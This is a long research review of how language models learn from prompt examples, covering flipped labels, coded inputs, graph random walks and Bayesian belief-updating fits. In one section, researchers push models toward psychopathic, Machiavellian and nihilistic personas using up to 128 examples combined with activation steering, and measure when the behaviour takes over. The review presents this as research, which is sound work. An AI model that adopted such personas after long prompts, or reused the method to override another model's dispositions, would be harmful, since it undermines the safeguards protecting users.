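Random labels remove only the correct pairing of inputs with labels. In classification tasks, this lowered scores by 2.6 points on average. Replacing the inputs with unrelated text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most tests. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points in models that predict the label directly from the input, though these models still did better than with no labels.

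A random label in a two-class task is also right half the time, so Min and colleagues ran a harsher test in which every label was wrong. In three of the four cases they report, the models kept 92% to 100% of the improvement that correct examples gave. In the fourth, classification with the 6-billion-weight GPT-J, accuracy fell by nearly 10 points.

Most of these models had 13 billion weights or fewer, and most of the prompts had 16 examples. Pan and colleagues found that the performance gap between correct and random labels is small at these sizes and grows with larger models and longer prompts. Min and colleagues' result therefore holds mainly where most of a model's performance comes from recognizing the task.

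### Labels that contradict what the model knows

Researchers can test whether a model would give up a familiar rule for a new one by flipping the labels, so that every positive review is labeled "negative" and every negative review "positive". Random labels can't test this because they follow no rule.

Suppose an observer thinks that the labels follow either their usual meaning or the reverse, with one label in ten wrong. Each flipped example adds ln 9, or 2.2 nats, of evidence for the reverse. If the observer starts from odds of a million to one against the reverse, it changes rules at the seventh example. With random labels, the evidence for the two rules cancels out, and the observer never changes. An observer who also considers that the labels might be random would, from the same odds, conclude that they are after about 27 such examples and would then guess. This could be why Lin and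 Lee found that random labels do more harm in longer prompts.

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran the flipped-label test on five model families from OpenAI and Google, with 16 examples of each class. They scored the answers against the true labels, so accuracy below 50% on a two-class task means the model follows the flipped rule. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with correct labels and 22.5% when every label in the prompt was flipped. If it had reversed all its answers, it would have scored 9.7%. Small models hardly changed their answers, and the GPT-3 models fell to chance but not below it.

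They also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", much as Pan and colleagues used symbols. Extra examples again helped large models more than small ones.

Training after pretraining also matters. With flipped labels, the accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell to as little as 31%, but the versions with instruction tuning (further training on tasks phrased as instructions) never fell below guessing. Yet instruction tuning improved accuracy with "foo" and "bar" as labels, by 9.6 points in the smallest model. It strengthened both task recognition and task learning, but recognition more. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) proposes tuning the model on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels. This restored the ability to follow flipped labels, even though the tuning data contained no flipped labels.

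Long prompts don't always complete the shift from recognizing a task to learning it. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) compared usual and flipped labels in LLaMA and Falcon models, using the longest prompts possible for each model and task. The models usually still did significantly worse with flipped labels. Given enough examples, an ideal observer would overcome any finite preference for the labels' usual meaning. Either these models don't add up the evidence that way, or they can't apply a reversed rule as accurately as a familiar one, and the comparison doesn't show which.

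### Tasks that need one example and tasks that need many

The number of examples a model needs also depends on whether it learned the answers in training. *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested LLaMA-7B on a knowledge task, naming a country's capital, and a categorization task, answering 1 for a string of six or more characters and 0 for a shorter one.

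A single example raised accuracy on the capitals task from 0% to 70%, and more examples added little. One pair, such as China and Beijing, indicates the task, and the model already knows the other capitals. Accuracy on the string task rose gradually and passed 80% only after more than seven examples. Part of the difference arises because guessing gives 50% accuracy on the string task and close to 0% on the capitals task.

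The network also handled the two tasks differently. Zheng and colleagues copied the internal vector at the end of a prompt with examples into a prompt without any. The model could then name capitals, but its accuracy on the strings stayed near chance because the information about the rule was spread over the positions of all the example answers. This is good evidence that recognizing a task and working out a rule differ inside the model. But the comparison is between two tasks, so it doesn't show that the model goes from recognizing a task to learning it as the prompt grows.

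In *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model recognized a task by checking whether a word for it, such as "capital", ranked high when they decoded the model's internal state at an example's label. When the model recognized the task, one example gave most of the benefit. When it didn't, the model copied the label of any example that resembled the query, and without a similar example it tended to repeat the first example's label. Copying from a similar example uses the pairs in the prompt, so it can look like task learning in a test with symbols even though the model has not learned a general rule.

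### Tests on newer models

The broad pattern holds in experiments from 2025 and 2026 on more recent open models, such as Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, with some qualifications about size and what the models learn.

Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, object that using symbols as labels leaves the inputs readable, so the model can still recognize the task from the reviews. They instead replace some of the words in the inputs. In the reversible version, they always replace a chosen word with the same other word (for example, "school" with "apple"). In the irreversible version, they pick a new random replacement each time, so there is no code to learn. The gap in accuracy between the two versions measures learning. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon reviews, with 60% of the vocabulary replaced.

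| Examples | Irreversible code | Reversible code | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.1% | 67.8% | 4.7 |
| 10 | 61.8% | 67.6% | 5.8 |
| 20 | 64.7% | 72.3% | 7.6 |
| 50 | 72.5% | 82.6% | 10.1 |

The gap grows with the number of examples, as expected if the model is learning the task. But it is small, and accuracy with the irreversible code also rose by 9.4 points, perhaps because the model learned from the words left unchanged. On two harder datasets, one on completing sentences and the other on working out what a pronoun refers to, the gap stayed below 4 points and didn't grow. It was also no larger in the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 than in the 8-billion one, so this kind of learning doesn't clearly improve with size.

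Small models still have trouble with flipped labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight datasets. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 79.3% accuracy with eight correct examples and 52.8% with eight flipped ones. The paper concludes that few-shot prompts can't override the meaning of labels at this scale. The evidence for such a firm limit is thin, because the longest prompts had only eight examples and the model's answers were still changing. On sentiment tasks, one flipped example lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, at which point the model gave the flipped label about half the time. With longer prompts, it might have done so more often.

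Recognition was stronger on another dataset, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing. The model scored 40.6% with no examples and 71.6% with eight examples whose labels had all been flipped to the wrong answer, so even mislabeled examples helped it recognize the task.

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, tested models with about a billion weights on prompts of 4 to 32 examples. Unlike Min and colleagues, they found that accuracy depended strongly on the share of correct labels. When at most a quarter were correct, extra examples made the models worse. All the models followed a consistently flipped rule better with examples than without. But accuracy on such a test starts low, because a two-class model that gets 80% right by the usual meaning scores only 20% against flipped labels. It could gain 30 points just by falling back to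 guessing.

*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) also found that prompting failed when the answers were flipped in a reasoning task about whether a series of steps leads back to the start. Models did much better after fine-tuning, which changes their weights by training them on the task.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the two abilities inside models of 3 to 34 billion weights. They scored every attention head (one of the parallel attention units in a layer) on how strongly it favored the prompt's labels as a group, and on how strongly it favored the correct label over the others. They then disabled the top 3% of heads on each score in Llama 3 8B.

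Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were one of the prompt's labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, that share fell by only about 10 points, but accuracy fell by about 30. The two abilities are therefore separable in this model. Recognition here means only finding the set of possible labels, whereas Pan and colleagues also include using prior knowledge to choose among them. All the prompts had eight examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether the balance between the heads changes with prompt length.

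In *Beyond Prediction* (October 2026), Liu, Wan and Liu tested how much of a rule models recover from 100 or 200 examples. Each input had seven or eight attributes, each set to low, medium or high, and a hidden rule based on a few of them determined the label. The models were Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma-2-27B and a 24-billion-weight Mistral model. They predicted new labels with 67% to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. When the researchers asked the models to state the rule and then applied the stated rule to the same inputs, accuracy was 50% to 63%. In their stated rules, the models named nearly every attribute as relevant.

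These rules are artificial combinations that are unlikely to have appeared in pretraining, so predictions well above chance are evidence of task learning. It is doubtful that the models inferred the rules, though, since they may have compared each query with similar examples instead. The examples contained enough information to identify every rule, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B recovered the whole rule in 97% of cases after training on the task. Liu and colleagues didn't compare task recognition with task learning or use short prompts, so their results don't show a crossover between the two.

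### Competition during pretraining

The two abilities can also change during training. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, measured both at 17 checkpoints in the pretraining of several open models, using the random-label and symbol tests with 16 examples each. They counted the abilities as competing whenever one accuracy rose and the other fell between neighboring checkpoints, each by more than 1 percentage point.

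Every model showed some competition, and some showed it more than half the time. Models with more intense competition tended to end up with lower in-context accuracy (correlation −0.59). Among the Pythia models, which differ only in size, competition started earlier in larger models but was mostly weaker.

The counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because two unrelated scores that both fluctuate will move in opposite directions about half the time. The correlation also comes from a small number of models, two of which don't fit the trend. Stronger support comes from combining two checkpoints (saved versions of a model), one that was best at recognition and one that was best at learning. Two small models combined this way outperformed a single model with more than twice as many weights.

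This is the counterpart of transience in small transformers, where the weights change while the test prompt stays the same length. It doesn't show that recognition and learning compete in a fixed model as the prompt gets longer.

### How well the parallel with small transformers holds

Task recognition resembles retrieval because it needs few examples and relies on what the weights store. Task learning keeps improving with more examples and works on mappings that the weights don't contain, so it resembles inference.

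| | Small transformer | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Stored tasks | A known list of K | Unknown |
| Test of inference or learning | A new task from the same source | Symbols, flipped labels or coded inputs |
| Exact prediction for each strategy | Yes | No |
| Effect of a larger network | Usually favors retrieval | Mostly favors learning |

In the last row, larger size brings out learning in language models, whereas Park and colleagues' wider networks, given equal computation, kept using retrieval on hundreds of chains. The difference may come from how the models were compared. The PaLM models all had the same training data and differed only in size, which is closer to Park and colleagues' comparison of networks trained for the same number of steps. In that comparison, the larger networks also did better on new chains. A larger language model may have had time to form the learning strategy.

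A more serious difference is that the symbol test requires little learning. If a model can already tell positive reviews from negative ones, a two-class prompt only has to convey which symbol means positive, which is one bit of information. Six classes allow only 720 possible assignments, or about 9.5 bits. By contrast, a new ten-state Markov chain has 90 unknown probabilities. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call learning could be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model matches the symbols to concepts from pretraining. Flipped labels have the same weakness, since reversing a familiar rule requires little new learning. The coded inputs and artificial rules are closer to new tasks, and models learn them less reliably.

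The same kind of circuit can also serve different strategies in different models. In the small classifiers, an induction head carries out the inference strategy. In language models, Yang and colleagues find that induction heads overlap mostly with the recognition heads, and that disabling them mainly stops the model from answering with one of the prompt's labels.

The clearest changes as the prompt grows appear when labels contradict what the model knows, as with flipped sentiment labels and Lin and Lee's altered addition. With correct labels, a change from recognition to learning might barely affect the answers, as happens with Markov chains seen in training. In a small transformer, researchers can avoid this problem by testing a chain they know was not in the training set. They can't do the same with a language model, because nobody can say which tasks its pretraining text contained or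 how close a new task is to the nearest of them. If a language model solves an unusual task after two examples, it may have learned the task quickly or recognized something the experimenter believed was new.

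## Can the point at which a language model changes be predicted?

In the Bayesian calculation, a crossover occurs where the evidence in the prompt cancels the starting odds. Nobody can work out either quantity for a language model from its training data, but researchers can estimate both from the model's answers and check whether the estimates predict answers not used in the fit.

### An S-curve with four constants

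In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 128 examples of a personality that the models normally avoid. Each example contained a question about whether the model would say a particular statement, followed by the answer a person with that personality would give. The five personalities were psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each had 1,000 questions, and the matching answer was "yes" for half of them and "no" for the rest. The researchers then measured the probability that the model would give the matching answer to a new question.

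They combined the examples with activation steering, which changes a model's internal vectors while it runs. They averaged the vectors in one layer over two contrasting sets of answers and subtracted one average from the other. Adding a multiple of this difference to the layer's vectors pushes the model toward the personality, and subtracting it pushes the model away. Their formula combines both influences:

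ln(odds for the personality) = b + a × m + γ × n^(1−α)

The symbols have these meanings:

- n is the number of examples in the prompt.
- m is the strength of the steering.
- b is the starting log-odds, with no examples and no steering.
- a is the amount that one unit of steering adds to the log-odds.
- γ sets the strength of the evidence.
- α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly further examples lose their value.

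If the k-th example adds A × k^(−α) nats, the total after n examples is about A/(1 − α) × n^(1−α), so γ is A/(1 − α). With α = 0, every example adds the same amount, as in the earlier calculations. This discount has the same form as the one Wurgaft and colleagues applied to training steps, because a model's loss also falls as a power of the number of examples. As before, log-odds of x give a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

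Setting the log-odds to zero gives the crossover:

n\* = [−(b + a × m) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose that b is −4, a is 2, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. The table shows the probability of a matching answer.

| Examples | Steered away (m = −1) | No steering | Steered toward (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% |
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 64 | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

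Without steering, the crossover comes at 16 examples. One unit of steering moves it to 4 or 36. The discount also makes the change more gradual. Without steering, the probability rises from 10% at about 3 examples to 90% at about 38. If every example counted equally and the crossover were still at 16, the same rise would happen between 7 and 25 examples.

### How well the formula predicts

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the constants to answers averaged over 100 random prompts for each combination of n and m. They split the steering strengths into ten groups, fitted the formula to nine and predicted the tenth. The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured values.

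| Model | All answers | Crossovers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The formula also fitted Llama 3.1 70B (correlation 0.98), which took on the personalities after only a few examples. The correlation was 0.96 for flipped sentiment labels on financial news, which needed many more examples, and 0.87 for traits that the model was already likely to show.

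These correlations are easier to achieve than they look. Between m = −1 and m = 1, the steering strengths were only 0.1 apart, so a held-out curve usually lay between two fitted ones. The test shows that the formula interpolates well between steering strengths, but not that it could predict the crossover for a new personality, because the constants would first have to be fitted to the model's answers on that personality. A correlation would also stay the same if every predicted crossover were twice as long as the measured one, but Bigelow and colleagues show the predicted boundary alongside the measured answers, and the two agree well.

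Every example in these prompts also supported the target behavior. The fits therefore show how consistent evidence accumulates, but not how a model responds when later examples contradict earlier ones.

The effect of steering is linear only over a limited range. For the first three personalities, the formula held for m between −3 and 3, and for the other two between −1.5 and 1.5. With much stronger steering, the probability of a matching answer moved toward 50% even after many examples. Steering had no clear effect on some models, such as phi-4-mini, and usually worked in only one or a few layers.

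### Markov chains in language models

Unlike personalities, Markov chains have a known ideal learning curve to compare models with. In their 2024 study of small transformers, Park, Lubana and colleagues also gave ten-state chains to Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. They wrote the states as digits separated by commas and counted only the probabilities that the models gave to digits. The chains were newly sampled, so the models could not have memorized them in pretraining.

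When the prompt did not mention Markov chains, the models' error lay between those of unigram and bigram inference, and larger models had lower error. Adding that the sequence was Markovian, and that only the last state affects the next, reduced the 70-billion-weight model's error considerably. So the models used some information about token order without being told to, and a description helped at least one of them use more.

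An error between the two formulas could come from a mixture of them or from an imperfect version of bigram inference. Park, Lubana and colleagues left decomposing these outputs into the four strategies to future work, so the experiment doesn't show whether a language model moves from unigram to bigram statistics as the prompt grows.

### Words that rearrange themselves into a grid

A random walk on a graph is also a Markov chain. If a graph connects apple to car, car to bird and bird to water, a walk at "car" goes to "apple" or "bird" with equal probability. In *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 familiar words at random on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the words that a random walk visited and measured the total probability the model gave to the current word's neighbors as the next word.

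They also looked inside the model. At each context length, they averaged the internal vectors of each word over the last 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. With a short prompt, the plot didn't show the grid. With a long one, the words lay roughly in a grid, although nothing in the prompt described one. To put a number on this, they used the Dirichlet energy:

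energy = sum over pairs of neighboring words of the squared distance between their vectors

The energy falls when the model's vectors for neighboring words on the graph move closer together. It reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park, Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model first infers the structure and then uses it to predict. The energy would also be zero if all the words had the same vector, but the plots show that their vectors differ. Results were similar, though noisier, after the researchers standardized the vectors.

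The words' existing meanings affected the outcome. The days of the week already form a ring in the model's internal representations. When the prompt linked them in a different order, the original ring still occupied the two main directions, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. But the model followed the new links once the prompt was long enough.

Park, Lee and colleagues rejected a simpler explanation, that the model copies. If "bird" followed "car" earlier in the prompt, "bird" is always a valid answer after "car". They calculated how accurate a perfect copier would be if each token were a random draw from v words. After n tokens, it would have seen the current word with probability 1 − ((v − 1)/v)^n. For a graph of 50 words, this is 87% after 100 tokens and 98% after 200. The copier's accuracy rises fastest at the start, but the model's rose slowly and then quickly.

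A copier that needs two sightings didn't match the model's accuracy either, but the comparison didn't include copiers that need more. In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026), Arditi argues that the model's copying circuits can both solve the task and account for the geometry. Disabling the attention heads in these circuits substantially worsened performance. Jack Ransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (2026), reproduced the grid-like plots, so the disagreement is about their cause and role.

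*Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) describes the reorganization mathematically as two kinds of convergence. Within a layer, the vectors for a word's occurrences gather into a cluster as the prompt grows. From one layer to the next, the cluster centers move toward an arrangement that matches the graph. This explains how the geometry could form, but not whether the model needs it to predict the next word.

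### Belief or copying

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, fitted a belief model to the same kind of task, using Llama 3.1 8B and walks on a 16-word grid or ring. Their formula for accuracy after n tokens is

accuracy = p₀ + (q − p₀) × 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x = b + γ × n^(1−α)

Here p₀ is the accuracy before the change, which they estimate from the first 100 tokens, and q is the accuracy after it. The other symbols mean the same as before, except that n counts tokens and b is the starting log-odds for using the graph in the prompt. The crossover is the earlier one without steering:

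n\* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

For illustration, b = −7, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5 give a crossover at 196 tokens. The experiment has a reported crossover near 200 tokens.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues also let b depend on how long a description each graph needs. Their encoding uses 4 bits per link, so the grid, with 24 links, takes 96 bits and the ring, with 16, takes 64. They set the starting log-odds to b₀ − λ × bits. The fitted λ was positive, which means that the model starts with lower odds for more complex graphs. They take this as evidence that the model infers structure, because they expect a copying circuit to treat all graphs alike.

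Two graphs can't establish this, because with only two descriptions, λ is just the gap between the two starting values divided by 32. Any reason for a later change on the grid would therefore make λ positive. For example, a copier has 48 moves to learn on the grid and only 32 on the ring. In one condition, the fit also pushed b₀ to the lowest value the researchers allowed (−15), which makes the estimate of λ for that condition unreliable.

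They then mixed stretches of grid and ring walks in a single prompt and found that the grid's crossover came later as the share of ring text grew. A copier could produce the same delay, because a prompt of the same length would contain fewer grid moves. In the illustration above, a prompt that is half grid would need 392 tokens to contain 196 grid tokens.

Their plots of the model's vectors are more suggestive. When the grid and ring shared the same words and each supplied half of the text, both shapes appeared, in separate directions. They argue that copying would have produced a single blend. But their numerical measure, a normalized energy, doesn't support the claim that the geometry becomes more graph-like with context. Lower values mean a better match, yet the energy rose from 0.785 at a short length to 0.828 at 1,400 tokens.

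The causal tests used pairs of 1,400-token prompts, one from each graph, that ended on the same word. Activation patching replaced the final token's vector in one prompt with the vector from the other. A score of 1 means the patch fully switched the model's preferences to those of the other graph. The score was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30. From layer 26 on, the patch also made the model favor links that had never appeared in the patched prompt.

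Kowalyshyn and colleagues regard the result for unseen links as evidence against pure copying. But the patched vector came from a prompt that could have shown those links many times, since each of the 48 moves occurs about 29 times on average in 1,400 tokens of a grid walk. The vector could therefore have carried an answer the model had already copied. A stronger test would leave a link out of both prompts and check whether the model can infer it from the rest of the grid.

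Steering had a smaller but more general effect. Adding the average difference between grid and ring vectors to a ring prompt produced 45% of the full shift toward the grid. Random vectors of the same length and vectors from shuffled graph labels produced 2% or less. The researchers conclude that copying and a representation of the graph's structure operate together. Their results are compatible with that, but the S-curve doesn't favor either explanation, because a copying circuit whose output grows with the number of matching moves could also produce one.

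### Does the model move as far as Bayes' rule requires?

An S-curve with fitted constants shows the form of the change, but a stricter test specifies in advance how much a model's predictions should change. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), Gupta and colleagues (2025) and Chlon and colleagues (2025) all compared language models' predictions with those of Bayes' rule, as part of a dispute over whether in-context learning is Bayesian at all.

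Falck and colleagues approached the question through martingales, which are sequences whose expected next value equals the present one. A Bayesian observer's predictions have this property. Suppose an observer considers every bias of a coin equally likely and has seen one head in two tosses. The observer's predicted probability of heads is 0.5, and the next toss is equally likely to move it to 0.6 or 0.4, so its expected value is still 0.5. The same would be true of an observer who moved only half as far, to 0.55 or 0.45. The result of a test for this property can therefore count against Bayesian updating, but it can't show that an observer gives the evidence the right weight.

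Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, measured how much evidence it takes to move from familiar rules to richer ones. Their task has 16 ordered inputs with labels 0 or 1, and 8% of labels flip at random. The familiar rules are thresholds, such as "1 from input 4 upward". The richer rules are intervals, such as "1 from input 4 to input 14". If input 15 has the label 0 twice, it could be an exception to the threshold rule, or the correct rule could be an interval that ends at input 14. The interval rule also predicts 0 at input 16, where the threshold rule predicts 1.

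The researchers built pairs of prompts that every threshold rule explains equally well. They placed the unexpected labels so that a single interval can account for them in only one of the two prompts. Bayes' rule gives the exact difference between the predictions for the two prompts, and they calculated what share of that difference each model produced. For example, if the log-odds should differ by 2 and a model's differ by 0.4, the share is 0.2.

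With three unexpected inputs, the share was between 0.09 and 0.43 in all 14 models. Any Bayesian predictor that gave intervals a starting probability of at least 0.5% would have had a share above 0.80. With a lower starting probability, the share would have started small and grown as unexpected labels accumulated, but none of the 126 measured curves did this. The 14 models come from only three lines of models with 7 or 8 billion weights, saved at different stages of training, so their results are not independent.

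The pattern of the responses also differed from that of a Bayesian predictor that considers intervals. That predictor's log-odds change by about one unit at the interval's upper end. This step occurs between neighboring inputs, not as the prompt gets longer. The language models showed no such step, and their predictions changed well below the interval's end. They behaved much like a learner that uses only thresholds and moves the threshold to fit the odd labels.

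Small transformers that Li, Chen and colleagues trained on the task did show the step. After further training on data without the interval rules, a network behaved as if the prior probability of those rules had fallen from 25% to about 4 in 100 million. Its responses still matched a Bayesian predictor with that new prior. The language models' failure is therefore not a limit of transformers in general.

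### The same answer with different weight

Two observers can give the same prediction and respond differently to the next piece of evidence. After one head in two tosses, another head moves the observer's prediction from 0.5 to 0.6. After 20 heads in 40, it moves the prediction only to 0.51. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the prediction the content of a belief and the amount of evidence behind it the weight. To measure the weight, they add new tosses and compare how strongly the old and the new evidence affect the prediction:

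weight = number of new tosses × (effect of the old proportion of heads / effect of the new proportion)

For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, the old proportion has four times the effect of the new one, so the old tosses have a weight of four times 16, or 64. This weight is the same whether the prompt lists the 64 tosses or only gives the counts. For language models, the weight depends on both the format of the prompt and the question. The table shows the models' weight for the 64 tosses when the researchers asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses, and when they asked for the probability that the next toss is heads.

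| Model | List, next hundred | Counts, next hundred | List, next toss | Counts, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Across nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, 64 tosses had the effect of 20 to 53 tosses when given as a list and 9 to 151 when given as counts. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. In Llama 3.1 8B, the weight behind the model's own prediction of the next toss was equivalent to only 17 tosses for a list of 64, and it hardly grew once the list was longer than 32 tosses.

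Li, Wu and colleagues propose that each answer depends on what the model recovers by attending to the text again, rather than on a running count of the evidence. A further result supports this. When three models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the counts and added the new tosses, and the weight was 58 to 67 for both forms. The answers followed the written totals even when the model had miscounted. Among the newest commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave both forms a weight near 64. That doesn't settle whether these two models keep a running count, because the researchers could see only their replies, and Claude's reasoning step can't be turned off.

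### Which findings are compatible

The belief model can fit well even when the language model weights evidence incorrectly. If a language model gives each example a fifth of the weight Bayes' rule assigns, γ is one fifth as large, but the answers still follow an S-curve. In the example with a crossover at 16, this would move the crossover to 400. The fits by Bigelow and colleagues therefore support the claim that evidence builds up against a starting preference, but they don't show that it builds up at the rate Bayes' rule gives.

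A steering vector can change a model's answer without acting like a lasting prior. Li, Wu and colleagues report that a vector kept in place at every position shifts the log-odds by an amount that new evidence doesn't remove, as the additive formula assumes. When they added the vector only once, at the end of a list of tosses, 16 new tosses erased most of its effect in the two 8-billion-weight models. In Llama 3.1 8B, at most 12% of the effect remained, compared with 42% for a difference that came from real tosses. A neutral passage of the same length didn't erase the effect, and Qwen3.8-27B kept it about as well as a belief formed from real tosses.

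The results on trained networks are compatible with the failures of pretrained models, because the networks had been trained on the task. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis et al., 2026) reports a similar contrast in a language model. The task was to recommend one of three flights after seeing a user's earlier choices. Before fine-tuning, Gemma 2 9B agreed with an ideal Bayesian adviser at close to the chance rate of one third. Fine-tuning on the user's true choices raised agreement to 69%, and fine-tuning on the Bayesian adviser's recommendations raised it to 84%. After the Bayesian training, simple probes could also read an approximation of the adviser's beliefs from the model's middle layers.

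The evidence doesn't fit the strict claim that a pretrained model stores one posterior probability and answers every question from it, because such a model would give a list of examples and the counts from that list the same weight. A crossover predicted for one prompt format may therefore not hold for another. The measured weights suggest that if researchers fit the four constants on prompts that list every example, then replaced most of the list with a summary, the crossover would come earlier in some models and later in others, even though the prompt contained the same information.
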